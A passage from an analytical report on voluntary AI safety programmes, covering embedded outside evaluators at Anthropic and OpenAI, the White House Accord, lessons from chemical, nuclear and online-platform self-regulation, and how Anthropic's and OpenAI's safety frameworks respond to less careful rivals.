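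OpenAI's terms look better compared with its own earlier practice than with Altman's promise. In the summer, the evaluators had three weeks and couldn't independently reveal that OpenAI had redacted something. Apollo now has six people for four months and can tell readers how redactions affected its conclusions. The improvement may not be due to the pledge, because METR and Redwood had already said after the pilot that they expected more transparency in future.

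### The dismissed researchers

The announcement came after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and he takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. All three researchers see the November programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge and say its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

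One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer".

The published terms support much of the dismissed employees' main complaint, though losing their jobs may have led them to judge OpenAI harshly. OpenAI does need to be able to enforce confidentiality, especially once outsiders work in the building. Whoever was right about the dismissals, the remaining staff have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over outside collaboration, and some will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

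### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Even generous access doesn't make an evaluator independent. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who examines them, and CNA reports that experts see this as a problem. A developer could favour evaluators it expects to be gentle without asking them to change a finding.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic regards this as temporary and eventually wants governments or a pooled fund to pay. A firm as large as Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep a client happy, especially when the two do other business together.

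METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept model access and free usage from developers, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could make its work harder by withdrawing this support. OpenAI, meanwhile, reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could show independence, but the two companies have still had recent dealings.

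A pooled fund would weaken these ties, because no developer would pay its own examiner. But each developer would be tempted to let the others fund it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its wording. Each company agreed to four layers of control: safeguards that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those safeguards, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them.

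The outside evaluator is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". That overlaps with Amodei's first step, but the clause mentions neither employee-level access nor publication. A company could apparently satisfy it by hiring an auditor for a few weeks each year and sending the report to its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also establishes no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

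The Accord includes provisions that Amodei's first step lacked, such as a board committee's duty to see that the company fixes the problems an evaluator reports. That duty can make the evaluator's report more useful. All six companies accepted these terms, including Nvidia, whose chief executive had just rejected the case for coordinated pacing. He gave up little by signing, because the text begins from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to what he had said at the conference.

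The next table compares the terms of the agreements with the original pledge. It does not show how well the companies are carrying out the agreements.

| Part of the pledge | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Employee-level access | Mostly | No | Not required |
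| Checks on whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Yes | No | Partly, through checks on its controls |
| Reports on incidents | Yes, and METR can publish them | Partly, through Apollo's study of internal use | Problems go to the board |
| Ongoing | Yes | Short first terms, with more planned | No term set |

More companies took part as the commitments became weaker. One company offered nearly everything in the pledge, a second promised the same but delivered much less, and six agreed to a version without the access that made the idea new. As of early December, Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only companies with named evaluators working inside them.

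The case that Anthropic's example pulled others along is strongest for Altman's promise, which it very probably shaped. The example may also have improved the terms OpenAI later gave, but OpenAI was under plenty of other pressure, including a lawsuit over safety that California filed in the same week as the announcement. The case is weakest for the Accord, which the summer's incidents and the White House's wish to avoid regulation explain at least as well. Amodei says only that the Accord "advocated similar steps".

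The Accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to fall short of Altman's pledge. When OpenAI announced its evaluators, it said they supported its commitments under the Accord and didn't mention the pledge. The programme looks adequate by the Accord's standard. A weak agreement gives a company that had promised more a lower standard to point to, even though first movers usually hope a common agreement will bring reluctant companies up to their level.

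Amodei has since proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. The requirement is one of five principles for frontier AI legislation in his November essay. The Accord's signatories also accept that its steps may one day belong in law. If Congress acts, it will have to choose between requiring access like METR's at Anthropic and requiring only an outside audit, which all six companies have already accepted.

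## How do shared safety programmes fail, and what does failure cost?

A shared safety programme can fail in five ways. One is empty membership, where a company signs a voluntary safety pledge and then changes very little. The launch formula covered all five with a single chance of failure, *f*, and a single loss, *L*, but they differ in who notices them and how they affect the next attempt.

| What goes wrong | How outsiders could tell | Effect on the next attempt |
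|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | Count the members on a date announced in advance | Harder if rivals conclude that nobody wants the measure, easier if those who refused explain why |
| Members join but don't comply | Check their conduct against records they don't control | Later promises are less believable, but the founder learns which duties need checking |
| The weakest performers join for the reputation | Compare members with non-members at the time of joining | Careful companies have less reason to want the label |
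| A poor early design becomes the standard | Compare it with the best existing practice, or see whether it catches known faults | Hard to undo, because every member has built around it |
| The founder withdraws | Obvious if it leaves, otherwise compare successive versions of its promises | Rivals may infer that even the keenest company found the measure too expensive |

When nobody joins, the founder bears most of the loss, but the other failures can hurt companies that did nothing wrong. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry. A founder that considers only its own *L* will therefore launch weak programmes too readily.

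### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion of chemical companies had fallen sharply during the 1980s, partly because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to help its reputation.

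The association required all its members to take part. They adopted codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for pollution. Each firm chose its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. One board member called the association's approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had expelled nobody.

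King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members, using records for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. The records came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register to which factories must report their emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated normal emissions for a facility of a given size and type, and measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate.

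Firms that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that check relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis showed any sign that membership helped.

Existing members of the association had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in it, so many of the firms in the programme in 1990 had probably joined the association for other reasons. King and Lenox also found little evidence that later entrants differed from existing members, and no rush of dirty firms to join. These results fit the other explanations better than the idea that the worst polluters joined for the reputation. Members may have ignored the codes or followed codes that required too little of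 them, and we can't tell which from emissions data alone.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to try to separate the effect of membership from differences between firms that join and firms that don't. Their method relies on factors that make a firm more likely to join but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure in New Jersey gives Dow a reason to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed in Louisiana.

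They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme, which is about four years of progress at the average rate for all the plants. In the earlier draft, which used fewer plants and looked mainly at pollution relative to plant size, they found no reduction and, in several versions of the analysis, increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence on how much it increased pollution is weaker.

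By contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method gave an effect less than a quarter as large, but even that would have saved $180 million a year. One possible reason for the difference is that an accident is public and damages the company's own plant, while a slow leak of chemicals mostly harms other people. If so, a shared AI programme might do more to prevent embarrassing breakdowns than to reduce risks that fall on outsiders.

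The association eventually learned from the programme's problems. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of Responsible Care as saying that the association had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that independent certification became mandatory for every participant in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that says his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. But by 2005, members had enjoyed the programme's reputation for about 16 years without any general requirement for outside checks.

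### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

The American nuclear industry designed a stricter programme. Its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant, and chief executives hear how their plants compare with others. The utilities' mutual insurer bases its premiums partly on those grades, so a bad grade can raise a utility's premiums.

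The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can close a plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice chosen to show the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. INPO could therefore threaten to report a stubborn member to an agency with the power to close its plant.

King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He noted that it dealt with fewer companies than Responsible Care did, and that regulation reduced economic competition between those companies. But the evidence for INPO's success is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that nearly every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no comparable firms outside it. Nuclear safety might also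 have improved without INPO, since the government tightened its own rules after the accident.

Leading AI developers are about as few as nuclear utilities were, or fewer, but they compete much harder. They also face a weaker regulator. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Embedded evaluators could do inspections like INPO's, but so far no insurer or regulator appears to have tied premiums or permission to operate to their findings.

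### A shared list of terrorist content

Online platforms started with a more modest measure. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that software computes from an image or video. A company that finds a terrorist video can add its hash, and the others can then look for copies without anyone sharing the video. The four companies set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and it later became an independent organisation. Pinterest, Dropbox and Discord are among the companies that joined.

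This is an information exchange much like the Frontier Model Forum's, and it attracted members beyond its founders. Small platforms had an obvious reason to join, since they could use a collection they could never have built themselves. But each member decides for itself what to remove, so a long list of members is weak evidence of what happens to a video once its hash is in the database.

Hash matching also finds only copies of material that somebody has already identified, and users can often defeat it by editing the video. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook reported finding more than 800 visually distinct versions of the footage.

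The original criteria were also a problem. They concentrated on groups on a United Nations sanctions list, most of them Islamist, and the Christchurch attacker belonged to none of these groups. This early design had become the standard, and its gaps became clear only after the massacre. The members then widened the criteria.

Mistakes are hard to find because outsiders can't inspect the contents. If a company wrongly adds news footage or evidence of a war crime, several platforms could delete it. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did, because no public register shows how much terrorist material each platform carries. A shared list of AI jailbreaks would raise similar difficulties, because publishing it for outsiders to check would also give it to attackers.

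### Have AI companies kept their pledges?

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the answers and settled the rest with colleagues.

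Stelling and colleagues similarly scored 12 safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives the scores of the eight companies in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
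| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The order is similar, but the second set of scores is much lower, mostly because Stelling and colleagues set a higher standard. They marked companies down for saying "may" instead of "will", while Wang and colleagues gave a point for any adequate public evidence of a step. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, so their results don't show whether the companies keep those promises. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 per cent, but that ranking needs some caution because SaferAI, the organisation that ran the study, had helped to write G42's framework.

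The average White House score across all 16 companies was 53 per cent. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they didn't produce either. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model, though some may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices already suited the commitments. If so, the high scores are poor evidence that signing changed anything. The later group included companies such as Palantir that mostly don't develop leading models, so some of the commitments fitted them badly. We can't tell from the scores alone whether those companies signed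 to improve their reputations.

The Seoul pledge had stronger wording. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes its promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risks below the company's own limits. When the frameworks were due in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories had missed at least part of the pledge. A missing framework is easy to detect because the pledge required a specific document by a set date.

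It is harder to tell whether a company follows the document than whether the document exists. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, where companies usually report their test results. Its draft framework had committed it to sharing such results. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, which xAI published in August, did not include the thresholds.

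### When the founder changes its mind

xAI was a follower. A founder that retreats can do more damage, because others may have joined on the strength of its participation. In the earlier example of an information exchange with five members, suppose that A, which started it, leaves after everyone has joined. Each remaining member now has only three partners, and E needs four, so E leaves. That leaves D with too few partners, then C, and finally B is alone. If E had left first, the other four would all have stayed. This assumes that the costs of membership continue from year to year, so members save money by leaving.

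A founder can also stay in a programme while withdrawing part of what it promised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic, the founder, still had the highest overall grade, a C+. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that one laboratory's retreat gives its rivals a market incentive to follow. The four retreats fit that account, but the companies faced much the same competitive pressure, and each might have retreated even if the others had not.

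Companies often don't fully disclose such changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of it. About 64 per cent of the material changes were at least partly silent, meaning that the company didn't say which commitment had changed, in what direction, or both. For 30 per cent, it didn't even mention the general area. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to be silent about weakening a commitment (70 per cent) than strengthening one (52 per cent).

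Those figures may overstate the decline a little, because Zhu counted a change as weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect. Language models also did most of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. Companies could easily remove much of the doubt by publishing a marked-up comparison with each revision, as Anthropic already does for its framework, so that anyone can see exactly what was removed. Zhu argues that laws should require a list of changes, whereas California's law only requires companies to justify material ones.

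Poor design can also persist after the people who chose it have left. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which copied the best existing provision on each of their criteria would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent. Companies had not adopted better provisions that others had already published. King lists a forum for creating new rules among the features of effective programmes. A founder could go further by setting a date on which the current rules expire unless the members renew them.

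### Pilots and delay

A developer can limit the cost of a bad design by trying it on a small scale. Take the launch example with *p* at 0.5 and a 35 per cent chance of visible failure, where launching was worth about 6.9 and waiting was worth 13.5. Suppose the developer can first spend 5 on a quiet pilot that reveals whether the programme works. If it doesn't, the developer stops, and nobody blames it. If it does, the launch still costs 20, and the programme is worth 57.5 on average. The whole plan is then worth

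0.65 × (57.5 − 20) − 5 = 19.4

With the pilot, starting is better than waiting. But a pilot can also discourage rivals, and if this one lowered *p* below about 0.39, waiting would again be better.

Whether a small pilot looks like a failure depends a lot on how many companies the founder invited. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a scheme is useful. Companies decide independently, and each accepts an invitation 60 per cent of the time if the scheme is useful and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. If the founder publicly invites four companies and one accepts, the pilot has two members and the rival should lower its estimate to 27 per cent. If the founder publicly invites one company and it accepts, the pilot also has two members, but the rival should raise its estimate to 75 per cent.

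A founder could invite only a company that it knew would accept, and the rival would then learn nothing from the acceptance. It would help if the founder announced beforehand how many partners the pilot needs, when it ends and what result would justify expanding it. Anthropic and OpenAI called their 2025 tests of each other's models a pilot, and no wider programme had followed by late 2026. Without a target set in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot failed or simply ended.

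Pilots work best for tests, reporting forms and other things that a few companies can try properly. They are less useful when the benefit depends on how many companies take part. In the five-member exchange, a pilot with only A and B would leave A with a loss of 6 even if the design were perfect, unless a pilot also cost less to run. A pilot of pacing would be worse, because two companies would slow down while their rivals caught up. A founder can rehearse the procedures for such measures without the sacrifice, for example by having companies report their progress to an inspector before anyone agrees to a limit.

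Delay is better than a pilot when the missing knowledge will become available anyway. If a year of research elsewhere would cut the chance of failure from 35 to 20 per cent, launching then would be worth 20 instead of 6.9, less whatever the developer lost by waiting. But some questions, such as whether rivals will report embarrassing incidents to each other, can't be answered until real members take part. Meanwhile, each company keeps building its own tests and formats, which makes a common system harder to adopt later.

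### Is a weak programme better than none?

A weak programme gives outsiders something to measure and improve. Criticism of Responsible Care helped bring in certification, and laws in California and Europe were based partly on voluntary AI frameworks. Voluntary promises can also survive a change of government. Wang and colleagues note that the Biden administration's executive order on AI was rescinded, but the companies' commitments to the White House were not.

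A weak programme may affect even companies that don't join. King and Lenox found that non-members began to improve faster after Responsible Care started, while members kept improving at the same pace. One explanation they offer is that the programme drew the attention of activists and other outsiders to non-members. If that is right, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect, because the programme was partly responsible for the non-members' improvement.

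The main argument against weak programmes is that they displace stronger rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Michael Givel, who used previously confidential documents from the trade association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. King and Lenox describe membership as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike, so outsiders don't know which to pressure. After an accident, a company can also cite its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent.

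Whether a voluntary programme is worth having despite displacement depends on how much risk it removes and how much it lowers the chance of a law. Suppose a law would remove half of some risk and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so it removes 20 per cent on average. A voluntary programme would remove 10 per cent while there is no law. The programme is worth having as long as the law still has at least a 25 per cent chance of passing. If the programme removes no risk, as seems to have been the case with Responsible Care and pollution, any displacement makes things worse.

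The wish to avoid a law can also make companies behave well. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson in which enough firms cut pollution to keep a voluntary programme credible, even though others free ride, because they would lose more under strict regulation. The threat of regulation has to be believable, because a company that expects no law has little to gain by keeping a weak programme respectable. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, adds that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on coercing the minority who free ride. For AI, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

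On balance, a weak programme seems worth starting if its members must publish enough for others to see that it is weak. Responsible Care did not itself require that much disclosure. Researchers could expose its problems only because the government separately required factories to report their emissions. Wang and colleagues had no such mandatory reports for AI and had to rely on what companies chose to publish, so they often couldn't tell a broken promise from one kept in private.

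## What do developers promise to do when a rival's safeguards differ from theirs?

A developer can also make promises that depend on what its rivals do. In upward matching, it promises to strengthen its safeguards when a rival's are stronger. In downward matching, it reserves the right to weaken them when a rival's are weaker. OpenAI's safety framework allows downward matching. Anthropic's did too until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote it to provide mostly for upward matching, from a lower starting point.

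### Anthropic's three commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" that covers three situations.

If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise applies when Anthropic has built a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

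Anthropic promises to be at least as careful as rivals that also have highly capable models, or soon will, but only if all of them are careful. If it has strong evidence that every one of these rivals can make the same kind of argument about its own models, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge it, and will delay its own highly capable models until it does.

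The last commitment, "general upleveling", covers individual safeguards on any model. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a single competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could introduce it for about the same cost or effort as the competitor, or less. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to meet or exceed the competitor's standard, but doesn't promise to delay anything while it tries.

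OpenAI's new monitoring of its models shows how the cost condition might work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead at about 20 per cent. Suppose Anthropic had strong evidence that this monitoring was significantly better than its own. If Anthropic could match it for 20 per cent or less, it would have to make a significant effort to do so. If matching it would cost Anthropic 40 per cent, the commitment probably wouldn't apply, because the condition compares Anthropic's cost with its competitor's and ignores how much safer its models would become. Anthropic also needs to know roughly what the competitor spent, which the competitor may not publish.

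Anthropic decides for itself whether its evidence is strong and its effort significant, and the policy defines neither term. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decides how to interpret it. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

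### What if one rival is careless?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary in his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz points out a large gap in these commitments. They don't cover the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong rival has weaker safeguards.

Suppose four other companies have highly capable models, and three can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Because the fourth can't, Anthropic is not committed to matching the three careful companies overall or to delaying its own models. It would still have to consider their individual safeguards under general upleveling.

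Anthropic also promises to keep its current protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do, and to publish a risk report every three to six months. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead anyway, partly because other companies' models would impose much of that risk without it, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

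A rival's weak safeguards can therefore still count in favour of an Anthropic release, even though the policy no longer has a clause about lowering safeguards. Anthropic can also be more careful than its commitments require. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate.

Both promises to delay also depend on a high threshold. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason, so that the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one, so if developers normally achieve the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power in a year, they would have to achieve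 an 81-fold increase.

METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that this threshold may not be far away. The finding isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's baseline is the fastest progress it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. If Anthropic concluded that it had crossed the threshold, it would need to know how close its rivals were before it could tell which of the commitments applied.

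### From a high starting point to a low one

Anthropic's earlier policies promised strong safeguards for dangerous models and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide them, but they also contained escape clauses. Williams and Freund describe the clause in the first version, from 2023, as very narrow. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it.

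The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, had a much broader clause. It applied if another developer posed a serious risk to the world because it had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

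Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this clause on 24 February with the three commitments, which have not changed since. It also separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and would lower it only if competitors did less, but now it starts from a lower level and will go above it only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

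The table simplifies the change for future safeguards on highly capable models when Anthropic has no clear lead.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one has weak safeguards | Strong safeguards, which Anthropic might lower | Lower level |
| All have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards, to match |
| Not enough to tell | Strong safeguards | Lower level |

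The last row may matter most in practice. Anthropic used to need evidence that a rival was careless before it could do less, whereas the new policy requires it to do more only if it has evidence that all its rivals are careful. Companies can't see much of each other's safeguards, so Anthropic will often be unsure how careful its rivals are, and the new policy lets it use the lower level when it is unsure.

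Anthropic's old policy, for example, called for a higher standard of security against theft once its models became more dangerous, but Anthropic never clearly defined that standard. The new policy instead refers to a security level, set by the research organisation RAND, that would protect a model against theft by a government. But that level appears only among the industry-wide recommendations, so Anthropic doesn't promise to reach it alone. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

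### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main justification is a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue without them, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence what happens. Anthropic wrote in February and again in July that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

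The argument depends on how much good a company does by staying near the frontier of AI development. Suppose a careless rival has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic has an independent 3 per cent chance of causing one if it carries on without strong safeguards. The combined risk is 12.7 per cent if Anthropic carries on and 10 per cent if it pauses. Carrying on would be safer only if Anthropic's research and influence cut the rival's risk to below about 7.2 per cent. That is possible, but the policy contains no estimate of this effect, and any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals could make the same argument.

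Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has also defended it by arguing that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If a model crossed a high threshold, Anthropic would have needed very expensive safeguards or a pause, so it had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He also says that the highest levels of security are currently impossible to achieve. More generally, he thinks companies make binding commitments before they know enough to choose them well, and can end up bound to something bad for safety.

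Karnofsky doesn't think rivals would currently follow if one developer paused alone. He believes some companies not far behind Anthropic would see the pause as a chance to overtake it. He also worries about a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. A company that paused during this period might look alarmist and find it harder to persuade anyone later.

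He sees much less value in the commitments about competitors. He thinks they signal Anthropic's intentions but have neither large benefits nor large drawbacks, because a company can't easily find out how well its competitors protect their models. He would rather have companies compete on the quality of their risk reports and safety plans.

### Honesty and broken promises

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have credibly signaled danger, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies a release would probably cause much less alarm.

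Williams and Freund became more positive after examining the policy closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and an escape clause meant that it did not strictly have to. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause alone and fall behind, keep its promise to pause and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly. The escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added only a little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic be honest about the limits of what it would do.

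They also welcomed general upleveling and encouraged other companies to adopt it. But they criticised Anthropic for still setting its own goals and judging its own progress. They thought it could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, without waiting for anyone else. They also argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

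Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old policy, but he criticizes the company much more for making the promise at all. In the first part of his commentary in thezvi, he argues that people had relied on it when making important decisions. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The old policy always had an escape clause, but Mowshowitz thinks a reader would have assumed it was for emergencies. The new policy makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its rivals from the start.

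This criticism is fair even if Karnofsky is right about the merits of the new policy. Anthropic gained goodwill from a promise that many people took to be firmer than it was. Rivals now have less reason to rely on its promises to match them, especially since Anthropic can revise those too. The board must approve any revision after consultation with the trust, and Anthropic must publish the changes, but no outsider can prevent them. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period and the pause does real harm to its own interests.

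### OpenAI's right to do less

OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, six months after Anthropic introduced a broader escape clause. In announcing the update, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

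Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this passage. OpenAI's conditions are stricter in some ways than Anthropic's were, because the rival must have released its system and OpenAI must tell the public. But OpenAI might not have to do much to stay more protective than the rival. If its safeguards blocked 95 per cent of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 60 per cent, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 65 per cent and still meet that condition. The main limit is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

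The two companies' clauses may be similar because both drew on METR's 2023 suggestion that developers leave themselves some flexibility in case less cautious companies rushed ahead. The similarity therefore doesn't show that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

| Clause | Direction | Trigger | Who decides | Public notice | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the lead | Upward, while the lead lasts | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | None specific to the clause | Ends with the lead |
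| Anthropic, careful rivals | Upward | Strong evidence that all relevant rivals can argue they have contained the risk | Anthropic | None specific to the clause | Highly capable models only |
| Anthropic, general upleveling | Upward | Strong evidence of one rival's better safeguard | Anthropic | None specific to the clause | Similar or lower cost; no promise to delay |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Downward | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Acknowledge the overall risk | Serious risk from the rival; press for regulation |
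| OpenAI, April 2025 | Downward | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Acknowledge the adjustment | No meaningful rise in overall risk; stay more protective |

These clauses concern voluntary safeguards, and a company must still follow the law even if a rival is careless. Both companies cover their legal duties in separate documents. When OpenAI (2026) published its document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

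### After the rewrite

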